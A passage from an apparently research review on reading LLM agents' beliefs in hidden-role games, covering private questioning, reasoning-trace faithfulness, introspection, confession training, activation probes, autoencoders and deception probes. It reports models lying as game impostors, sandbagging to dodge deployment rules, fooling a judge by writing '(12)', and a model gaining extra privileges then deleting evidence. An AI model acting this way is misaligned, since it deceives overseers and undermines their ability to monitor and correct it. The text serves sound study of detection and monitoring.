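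Less obvious features of the wording also affect models' answers. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites experiments in which questionnaire answers depended on the order and labels of the options, and others in which answers changed when researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning. Researchers can reduce such effects by shuffling the order of the players and reversing the scale in half of the calls.

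Earlier answers can anchor later ones. MafiaScope can insert an agent's previous assessment into its next question, which helps the agent build on its earlier conclusions. But if an agent writes "Casey: Mafia, 55" on thin evidence, seeing that answer again may lead it to repeat or strengthen the accusation even if it has learned nothing new about Casey. Karpov calls this an "anchoring ratchet" and warns that it may account for some of the agents' growing commitment over a game. The acting agent never sees these answers, so the reported beliefs could become firmer than the beliefs that guide its play.

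### Why a stable answer may still be false

An agent can also give the same false answer every time. The copy questioned in private has read the same instructions as the player, including any instruction to hide its role, so a Mafia member may call its partner a villager as consistently in private as in public. A promise of confidentiality may change this, if the model believes it. A researcher can detect such role-playing by asking about facts stated in the context, such as the partner's role, but this check doesn't work on villagers because they have no comparable secret.

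An agent may also give the answer the questioner seems to want. Martorell and Bianchi cite evidence that models shift towards socially desirable answers when they can tell that someone is assessing them. In Mafia, asking an agent to name the most suspicious player may lead it to produce a suspicion it didn't have.

The agent may also infer its answer from what it has done. After it votes for Casey, the vote is in its context, so it can infer that it must have suspected Casey. Karpov found that suspicion rankings collected after a vote matched the vote much more closely than those collected before it. Reasons are especially easy to invent. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that people also often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

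### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not accurately record what they think. Researchers usually test it by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B, and picking out the cases in which the model switches to B. If the model's reasoning in those cases never mentions the professor, they count it as unfaithful.

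By this test, traces leave out a lot. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study of models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in which faithfulness fell as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. In the paper's own experiments on open-weight models, 87.5% of reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers. Both comparisons rely on keyword matching, so the figures are rough, but a study that saves only the final answer to a private question may lose information that the reasoning contains.

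*Lie to Me* also found that models in every family were less faithful about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. This matters for games like Mafia, where players constantly apply social pressure. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet judge did the grading and 82.6% when an automated pipeline did, so a faithfulness percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

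The hint test may also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a villager might turn against Logan because Casey pointed out a contradiction in what Logan said. If the villager's reasoning cites the contradiction but not Casey, it may still describe what changed the villager's mind.

How reliable a reasoning trace is also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but that models can also keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A model probably needs written reasoning to compare several players' stories across three rounds, but a Mafia member knows who its partner is without it, so its trace could give any justification.

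### Can models report their own states?

A private question may also be about something the model has no access to. Evidence is mixed on whether language models can *introspect*, meaning report their own internal states.

One way to test for introspection is to see whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported evidence that models can do this, but the models it tested predicted poorly when the behaviour involved long outputs, such as writing a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that frontier models have some privileged access to how they would respond, though the skill doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

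A more direct test is to change the model's internal state and ask the model whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to a model's activations while it answered a question about injected thoughts. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may make up other details of their experience.

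Models may be able to do more than their default answers suggest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5% with no false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the models' sampled text denied an injection, but their token probabilities showed they had registered it. This is another reason to read probabilities where possible.

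Several experiments suggest that models reporting a concept injected into their activations may notice only that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that something is odd without knowing what it is, and then guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues also tested prompts that pushed a model towards a concept without any injection into its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection anyway.

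Models can also use clues that anyone could see when they report on themselves. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which a model states its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its text is. Models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the true setting was.

A model's answer may not reflect information present in its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the model's training, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the activations 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the researchers made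 the change at a later layer.

Martorell and Bianchi ran the experiment closest to asking an agent a private question during a game. After every turn of 800 conversations, they asked small and medium-sized models to rate states such as happiness or focus from 0 to 9, on a side branch that they then discarded. They also trained probes to read the same states from the models' activations. Compared with an ordinary next message, the rating question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted it as much. Where rating and probe were reliably related, the reading from before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading at the moment of answering explained 13.6%. Discarding the branch kept the question from affecting the rest of the conversation, but the question still changed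 the state the researchers wanted to measure.

These findings are less of a problem for the question "Is Casey Mafia?" than for questions about moods or motives. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical view that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. A copy of an agent can do the same by rereading the game, without inspecting its activations, although the acting agent may never have reached the same conclusion. The copy can't answer "Why did you vote for Casey?" this way, because the game history records the vote but not what produced it.

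### Training models to report honestly

Developers can also try to train models to report more honestly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, in which a model finishes a task and then writes a second output that is rewarded only for honesty. If the model cheats on the task and then admits it, it keeps the task reward and also earns the reward for confessing. Barak and colleagues expect training to favor honesty because an admission is usually easier to write, and easier for a judge to verify, than a convincing lie.

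In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and a judge that was bad at counting graded the result. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge graded the confessions, but their accuracy kept rising to nearly 100%.

In tests where models deliberately answered badly to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers, they often admitted the wrong answers but not the motive. A Mafia agent might similarly admit that it voted for a villager but not that it knew the player was a villager. Barak and colleagues also found that models are more likely to miss a failure caused by confusion than an intentional one, so this training may help more with liars than with mistaken villagers.

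In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When questioned, these models were more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even under pressure to conceal them. A Mafia member is in a similar position, since its instructions require it to keep a secret.

Both methods change the model that does the task, so using them in a study would also change the player. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that stay off while the main model works. In a game, the agent would play with the original weights, and only the questioned copy would use the extra ones. Honest reporting may also fade with further training: *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes models' disclosure of their failures as unstable under reinforcement learning. Researchers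 therefore can't assume that a new version of a model reports as honestly as the last one.

### Judging reports by what they predict

A sceptic can fairly object that a belief report is just more text from the same model, written under the same instructions as its public lies. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that accurate behaviour alone often can't establish introspection. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that researchers should use a self-report to measure a state only after showing that it tracks the state as it was before the question was asked.

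Karpov relies on whether the agents' private reports predict their actions. In the MafiaScope games, innocent agents voted for the player they had privately ranked first far more often than chance, which would not happen if the reports were unrelated to their votes.

This is a good defence of the reports as a research tool, but their predictions need to be compared with a fair baseline. If everyone has been accusing Casey, any reader of the discussion could predict a vote for Casey. A private report adds information only if it predicts the agent's vote better than another model can from the same context. The test also works poorly for the Mafia, who often have good reason to vote against their beliefs.

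A report can predict a model's behavior without describing its actual computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) presents two relevant case studies. In one, a monitor could tell when a hint had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In the other, the researchers found internal representations that influenced the model's answers, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. A report that predicts well is enough for forecasting votes, but to claim that an agent knowingly lied, a researcher also needs evidence that the agent held the reported belief when it spoke.

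Before relying on a new private question, a researcher can run these tests:

1. Ask about facts stated in the context, such as the agent's own role, its partner's role and who has died.
2. Read a sample of raw answers, and check whether missing answers cluster on certain players, seats or rounds.
3. Ask at least five times at the same fixed points, including quiet phases, and measure how often the answers differ.
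4. Reword the question, shuffle the names, reverse the scale and remove any sentence that hints at an answer.
5. Ask with and without the agent's earlier answers.
6. Ask with the discussion removed, to find the model's default preferences.
7. Add decisive evidence to a copy of the context, such as a confession by Casey's partner that names Casey, and check that the answer moves.
8. Collect the answer before the agent acts, and compare how well it predicts the act with a prediction by another model that has read the same context.

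## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

An agent may lie in answer to a private question, however well the question is worded. A researcher who runs the model locally can instead read its activations just before the agent speaks or votes, usually with an activation probe. The researcher then has to show that the model held the belief and that the probe didn't compute it from other information in the activations.

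### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether villagers believe Casey is Mafia. They have agents play a few thousand games, with roles reassigned each game, and save a list of activations whenever a villager is about to vote. The list comes from one of the model's layers, at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of the vote from that position. The game engine labels each list 1 if Casey was Mafia in that game and 0 if not. The researcher then fits a formula that predicts the label from the list.

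If **h** is the list of activations, the simplest formula is

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The formula, called logistic regression, multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability. Fitting it means choosing the weights that give the correct labels high probability, while the language model stays unchanged.

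For example, if a model had only two activations, fitting might give the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −0.5. Activations of 1.2 and 0.4 would then give a total of 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and *p* would be 0.82. Activations of 0.1 and 0.9 would give a total of −1.2, and *p* would be 0.23. If the hidden fact has more than two possible values, such as which of four players is the chameleon, the probe computes one total for each value. It then raises e to each total and divides each result by the sum of the results, so totals of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If the hidden fact is a number, linear regression can predict it from the activations.

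Real lists contain thousands of activations, so a probe can have more weights than there are training games and fit the labels perfectly by chance. The researcher therefore fits the weights on one group of games, uses a second group to choose settings such as the layer, and reports accuracy on a third. All the lists from one game have to go in the same group. Roles stay fixed during a game, so if its lists were split between groups, the probe could use some peculiarity of the game to predict the roles. Mafia members' lists also have to be handled separately, because their contexts name their partner and including them would make the probe look better at reading villagers than it is.

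### Decoded beliefs and verbal answers in three games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu, applies this method to three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. It covers five hidden facts in three kinds of game.

In the repeated matrix games, two players each choose A or B, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. A program, not the model, generates the history of earlier rounds, which the model reads before picking the next move. A version with no history tests whether the activations contain the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

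In Generalized Kuhn Poker, three copies of a model bet over three rounds with a deck of 20 numbered cards, and the hidden fact is an opponent's card. In four-player games of The Chameleon, the hidden facts are the secret word and the chameleon's identity.

Sobotka and colleagues collected 4,000 matrix games, 2,000 poker games and 1,168 games of The Chameleon, and kept a fifth of each for testing. They also privately asked the model about the same fact in the same context, and had it answer without reasoning first. They scored discrete facts by accuracy and strategies by the distance between the predicted and true probabilities. For example, if an opponent plays A 60% of the time, a prediction of 70% is off by 0.1.

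For all five facts, the decoded beliefs were more accurate than both random guessing and always naming the most common value. They were also more accurate than the verbal answers for four of the five, and some of the verbal answers were barely better than always naming the most common value.

The secret word was the exception. An ordinary probe needs a fixed list of possible answers, but each category in The Chameleon has its own 16 words, and the data contain one game per word. Sobotka and colleagues instead measured which of the model's internal representations of the 16 candidates was closest to the activations. This method involves no fitting, and it did worse than asking the model.

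That exception suggests a problem with the other four results. The probes that beat the verbal answers were trained on about 760 to 2,600 solved games, while the model answered without any. A poker probe can learn from those games how Llama tends to bet when it holds a high card, which the model itself may not have learned. The only reading that lost was the one without training. It may have lost because its method is crude, but the comparison probably overstates how much information the models hold and leave out of their answers. A fairer test would use the same solved games to correct the model's stated probabilities before comparing them with the probe's.

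Letting a model reason before it answers also makes its answers more accurate. When Sobotka and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the private questions, the models reasoned in writing first, and their answers were much more accurate for almost every fact. Nobody outside the companies that made these models can probe them, so we don't know whether their activations still contain information that is missing from their answers.

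### When a belief takes several steps

The same experiments show that decoded beliefs get worse when the model has to combine inferences. The test is a matrix game in which the model has to work out which of two types its opponent is.

In the easiest version, the prompt gives each type's habits. In one example, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%. If the history contains six As and two Bs, the second type is

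(0.63 / 0.28)⁶ × (0.37 / 0.72)² ≈ 34

times as likely to have produced it. The model only needs to estimate how often the opponent plays A and find the closer match. With the larger models, probes identified the type more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The second version has blue rounds and red rounds. One type might play A 50% of the time in blue rounds and 82% in red, and the other 80% in blue and 5% in red. The model has to keep two counts and then combine them. Accuracy fell below 65%.

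In the third version, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs, and the model has to derive the habits from them. Suppose the model would earn 3.7 for playing A against A, 9.1 for A against B, 8.5 for B against A and 4.2 for B against B, and the opponent loses whatever the model wins. In equilibrium the opponent plays A with the probability *q* that makes the model's two options equally good:

3.7*q* + 9.1(1 − *q*) = 8.5*q* + 4.2(1 − *q*), so *q* ≈ 0.51.

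The other type's payoffs in the same example give *q* = 0.70. The model can compare the types with the history only after that. Accuracy either fell further or levelled off, and for some models it was close to chance.

When Sobotka and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy fell in the same way, as did the accuracy of the verbal answers. The drop is therefore probably not due to a linear probe being too weak to read a more complicated belief. A lack of evidence in the prompt can't explain the drop at the second step, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with two steps than with one. Two sets of habits give more chances to tell the types apart, and a model that writes out its reasoning can use them. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, got worse like the open models. Weaker evidence may explain part of the drop at the third step, since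 51% and 70% are harder to tell apart than 28% and 63%.

These models seem to struggle to chain such inferences without writing anything down. Suspicion in Mafia often depends on a chain (Logan defended Casey, Casey turned out to be Mafia, and Logan had no innocent reason to defend Casey). If an agent reasons in writing before it votes, a reading taken before that reasoning may miss the conclusion. A later reading will capture the conclusion, but by then it is also in the text.

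### Whether the probe does the inference itself

The main objection to probes is that they can learn to infer the answer themselves instead of detecting a belief the model already holds. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if activations preserve all of the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a probe might learn that players who vote late tend to be Mafia, using activations that only record who voted when. Researchers can test for this in several ways, each of which excludes a different explanation.

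Good results on unseen games can't come from memorising particular games, but they could still come from habits the model shows in every game, such as betting high with good cards.

Fitting the same kind of linear model to the raw record of the game tests whether the language model's activations are needed. Sobotka and colleagues gave such a model the past moves and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the description of the two types. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, since that strategy is little more than a count of past moves. For the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, it did no better than chance, while the probe did much better. Six plays of A suggest the first type in one game and the second in another, depending on which type plays A more often, and a weighted sum of the raw record can't express that dependence.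 The language model must have combined this information before the probe read it. A stricter control would use a copy of the network with random weights, since an untrained network also mixes its inputs in ways that a linear probe can exploit.

Training a probe on random labels measures how much it can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever it appeared, and trained the probes again. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo's activations encode. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear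 probe and 4.5 for the network.

In a game, the random labels have to preserve any shortcut the researcher is worried about. A villager in a seven-player Mafia game with two Mafia starts out facing six other players. If the first night and the first vote each remove another villager, two of the remaining four are Mafia. A probe could therefore raise its estimate for each player from 33% to 50% just from the number of players left. To detect this, the researcher can shuffle the real labels among games at the same stage, which keeps the proportion of Mafia at each stage but breaks every other link between labels and activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle to check probes that predict success or failure from a model's activations partway through a text. All 50 of its main probes beat their shuffled versions,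 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels create an unnatural task for which the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. This accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't isolate the effect of either.

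*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and predicts each block with a probe trained only on earlier ones. A probe that needs a lot of data predicts the early blocks poorly, which adds to the total number of bits. With two equally likely types, 1,000 labels take 1,000 bits to transmit without a probe. The savings that Sobotka and colleagues measured at the best layers would cut this to about 540 bits for Llama, 550 for Qwen3 and 830 for gpt-oss. The opponent's type is therefore fairly easy to read from the activations of Llama and Qwen3, but much harder to read from those of gpt-oss.

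Changing the prompt tests whether a result depends on incidental wording. Sobotka and colleagues renamed the actions, replaced card numbers with letters and reordered blocks of text. They also recast the matrix game as a decision by a company's chief executive, and The Chameleon as a hunt for a spy among four analysts. Decoded beliefs remained more accurate than verbal ones, again except for the secret word. The smaller models became much worse at inferring the opponent's strategy and the secret word. Because the researchers reran the whole experiment, their results show that the finding recurs under new wording, but a probe fitted to one wording may still fail on another.

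Even a probe that passes all these tests may read information that the model never uses. Sobotka and colleagues accept this and define a decoded belief as an accurate estimate available to the model when it acts, whether or not it has any effect. In Llama, the opponent's type becomes much easier to decode around layer 30, and the next move becomes easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. We would expect this order if the model used the estimate, but it is only a correlation. When Sobotka and colleagues edited the activations directly, the effect on moves was weak.

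### Separating a belief from the truth

A probe trained on true roles learns whatever in the activations predicts the truth, which may differ from what the agent believes. For example, if players whom everyone accuses on the first day nearly always turn out to be innocent, the probe could learn to treat such accusations as a sign of innocence. It could then give a low probability of being Mafia to a player the agent is convinced is guilty. Studies of deception are often about the agent's mistaken beliefs, and this kind of probe tends to output the correct answer instead.

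One remedy is to train a second probe to predict what the agent would answer in private. Sobotka and colleagues did this in the matrix games and found that the model's answers were usually easier to decode than the truth, even though the activations came from a context without a question. This is some evidence against one worry about private questions, that the model makes up its answers only when asked.

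Another remedy is to use cases in which a belief and the truth differ by design. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used short stories in which a character either sees or misses a change. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and saved the activations at the last token. They labeled each statement for whether it was true and for whether the character would think so.

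They trained a separate linear probe on each *attention head* of Mistral-7B, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most could not predict Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it correctly more than 80% of the time. Noor's belief is harder for a linear probe to predict because "almond" is right if Noor saw the swap and "oat" is right if Noor didn't. Neither the statement nor the word "sees" is enough to predict the label by itself, so some heads must already have combined the two.

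Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these representations. They pushed the activations of the best heads in the direction that the probes associated with "true for Noor but false in fact", and asked the model what Noor believed. When Noor had missed the swap, Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66%. When she had seen it, accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories in which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, compared with 32% after random pushes. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same push raised accuracy on missed swaps from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The push seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to say that Noor was mistaken, without improving its ability to distinguish stories in which she was mistaken from those in which she wasn't.

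"Self" in the paper's title refers to the beliefs of an all-knowing reader of the story, but a villager in Mafia doesn't know everything. To train a probe for Logan's second-order beliefs, a researcher could use Casey's private answers as labels, which Karpov already uses to grade Logan's reports.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which Belinda Li's group used probes to decode the state of objects from a model's activations. In text adventure games, the probes could distinguish facts that the text had not yet settled from facts it had ruled out. A probe for Mafia must likewise distinguish having no idea about Casey from thinking that Casey is innocent.

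*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) tested how general the result is by probing models of different sizes, using control tasks to rule out confounds. Larger and fine-tuned models represented beliefs better, but changes to the prompt that kept its meaning could still damage the representations. Nguyen, reviewing this work, notes that even a model with 70 million parameters accurately represented what an all-knowing reader would believe. Such a small model can barely hold a conversation, so decoding a fact from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model can reason with it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) study the mechanism.

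### Turning activations into text

A probe can only be used for the question it was trained on. Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. With such a model, a researcher could ask about any player or suspicion without training a new probe.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about another model's activations. The oracle is usually a copy of that other model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, where the researcher inserts the saved activations, followed by an ordinary question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers asked the question with the two options in each order and compared the oracle's scores for the two words, which reduces the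 effect of any preference for the option that comes last. The same design would work for the question "Does the model believe that Casey is Mafia or a villager?"

The oracle's confidence needs checking too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to measure it in tests on models trained to keep a secret word. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. When the researcher could list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one worked best. Hidden-role games suit this method because the players and roles are known in advance.

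A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in words without being given a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to write this description and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward. Training uses no labels, so in principle the description can mention a belief that nobody thought to look for.

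The clearest uses of this method on agents come from safety audits rather than games. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. A natural next step would be to study an agent that hides evidence while playing Mafia.

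Bazzani and Mossing also found better-controlled evidence that models have information they don't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The autoencoder wasn't trained on these questions, so this result avoids the main weakness of the comparison between probes and verbal answers. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so stronger models may have less information that they don't report.

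These tools face an objection similar to the one raised against probes. A describer may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and then comment on that text, which critics call *text inversion*. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this with models that had learned to hint at different secret words. Descriptions of the models' activations on identical text differed according to the secret word, which text inversion can't explain. But those secrets were in the models' weights, whereas in Mafia the evidence about Casey is in the transcript. A describer that recovers part of the transcript could infer from it that Casey is suspicious and report that inference as the agent's belief. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that access to activations beats reading the transcript only for information that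 the input doesn't contain. A study therefore needs to compare the tool with another model that has read the same context.

Descriptions can also be vague or wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about a particular awards ceremony, which a tool might reduce to "an award ceremony was held" or describe with the wrong host. In a game, a tool might similarly report only that "the player suspects someone", or name the wrong suspect. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made descriptions vague. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that oracles can also miss concepts that are present in the activations, so a concept's absence from a description doesn't show that it is absent from the activations.

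Questions about causes seem especially hard to answer from activations. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in training, but training longer and changing the method did not improve it further. They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. If so, these tools may show whom a villager suspects but not whether Casey's accusation changed the villager's vote.

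### Practical limits

All these methods need access to activations, which the companies behind GPT-5 and Claude don't give to outside researchers. Even with open weights, the model has to fit on the researcher's hardware. Sobotka and colleagues used only models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and used compressed versions of the two larger ones, though uncompressed Qwen3 models gave similar results.

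A probe also needs many finished games. At the rate Karpov reported, playing 2,000 games of seven-player Mafia would take 54,000 model calls. After that, each reading takes almost no compute, whereas private questions add hundreds of calls to every game. Autoencoders don't need labels, but running one on every token of a long game takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text. This helped reveal fabricated facts, which left traces throughout a passage, but it hid secret words, which showed up mostly at the start of a reply. Testing is needed to learn whether suspicion of Casey follows either pattern.

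How well probes transfer is the least certain part. A probe is fitted to one model's activations and can't simply be moved to another model. Within a model, the direction that Zhu and colleagues found for one type of question also changed answers to two other types, but all three used the same kind of short story. A probe fitted to "player 3 is the chameleon" has no output for a fifth player or for a werewolf. Adding a statement such as "Casey is Mafia" to a copy of the context, as Zhu and colleagues did with their stories, would let one probe cover every name. But the added statement would also change the activations the researcher wants to read, which is a problem that private questions have too.

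Some researchers probe for lying instead of particular beliefs, hoping that a single signal will work across games. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes statements from Werewolf and Among Us in its data for this purpose.

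## Detecting from activations that a statement is a lie

A belief probe estimates what an agent believes about one question, such as whether Casey is Mafia. A *deception probe* is the same kind of classifier, but it estimates whether the agent is being deceptive at that moment, whatever the subject. If an impostor in Among Us claims to have been in Storage when it was in Electrical, a good deception probe gives the claim a high score, but the score doesn't show where the impostor really was. With a deception probe, the researcher doesn't have to choose in advance which beliefs to look for, and one probe can in principle check every statement in a game.

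### What counts as a lie

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines lying as intentionally stating something false, and deception as any action or statement, true or false, that aims to mislead others for advantage. An impostor who makes a true statement to divert the discussion is deceiving without lying.

*Telling FIBS* covers only *knowing falsehoods*, meaning statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intent. Such a statement may happen to be true. For example, a crewmate who invents a story about Blue using a vent is lying even if Blue did use one. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence for what a model believes: the context clearly states the fact, the model gives a different answer once researchers remove a pressure to deny it, or the model's training required it to learn the fact. Games mostly supply the first kind, because each player's prompt gives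 its role and lists what it has seen and done.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier linear probes and notes that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when its training labels identify lies.

### Training on honest and dishonest text

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained their probes on Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, using several sets of contrasting texts. TruthfulQA pairs factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. DishonestQA uses the same questions and answers but adds an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. RepEng comes from earlier research on models' internal representations. They saved the activations of each text's last ten tokens at layer 20 of 40, then fitted a logistic regression to separate the two groups of texts.

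The researchers then applied the probe trained on trivia questions, with its weights unchanged, to text from Among Us. The trivia questions don't mention crewmates, vents or votes, so if the probe also works on the game, it can't be relying on the game's vocabulary. It must be using something the two kinds of text share, which the researchers hope is dishonesty.

They report results as *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive statement scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest statements at 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The three lies score higher than four, three and two of the honest statements respectively, which is 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75.

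AUROC averages over all thresholds, so two detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at the threshold a researcher would use. *Telling FIBS* compares a probe with a text-only monitor on the same set of steps, taken by agents that sometimes had a hidden task. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.976. When each threshold was set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the probe caught 73% of the steps after a hidden task began, and the text monitor caught 35%.

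### The Among Us sandbox

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version of Among Us has five crewmates and two impostors. Impostors kill crewmates and pretend to do tasks. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss for three rounds and then vote. The prompt explains the rules but gives no examples of deception. At each step, the agent summarizes what it remembers, writes its private thoughts and chooses an action.

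To compare models, the researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. They gave each model separate Elo ratings, as used in chess, for winning as an impostor and as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher ratings as impostors than other models but were not clearly better as crewmates.

The detection experiments used 400 other games between Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4. GPT-4o-mini used each player's role, memory, thoughts and action to rate the step from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception, and the researchers turned these ratings into yes-or-no labels. The RepEng probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUROC was above 0.95 when the researchers applied the probes only to the deceptive statement, without the reasoning before it. About 77% of actions were not speech, so the overall deception figure largely reflects detection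 of moves such as kills and faked tasks.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has an automatically generated description based on the texts that activate it most. They picked the features that differed most between honest and dishonest versions of DishonestQA, then tested how well each one separated impostors from crewmates.

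The best feature, "The assistant should promote and embody honesty", scored 0.967, and "Acts of deception and dishonesty" scored 0.851. Four other features related to honesty scored exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. Another feature, described as covering contexts that involve deception or lying, scored 0.182, so it separated the roles fairly well but in the wrong direction. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to text that analyses deception, which crewmates produce when they discuss suspects. A feature's description is therefore a poor guide to what it detects in a game.

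They also strengthened the top features in Llama to see whether impostors would become more honest. Small changes had no visible effect and large ones made the model incoherent, so these features may predict deception without controlling it.

### When the probe detects the role

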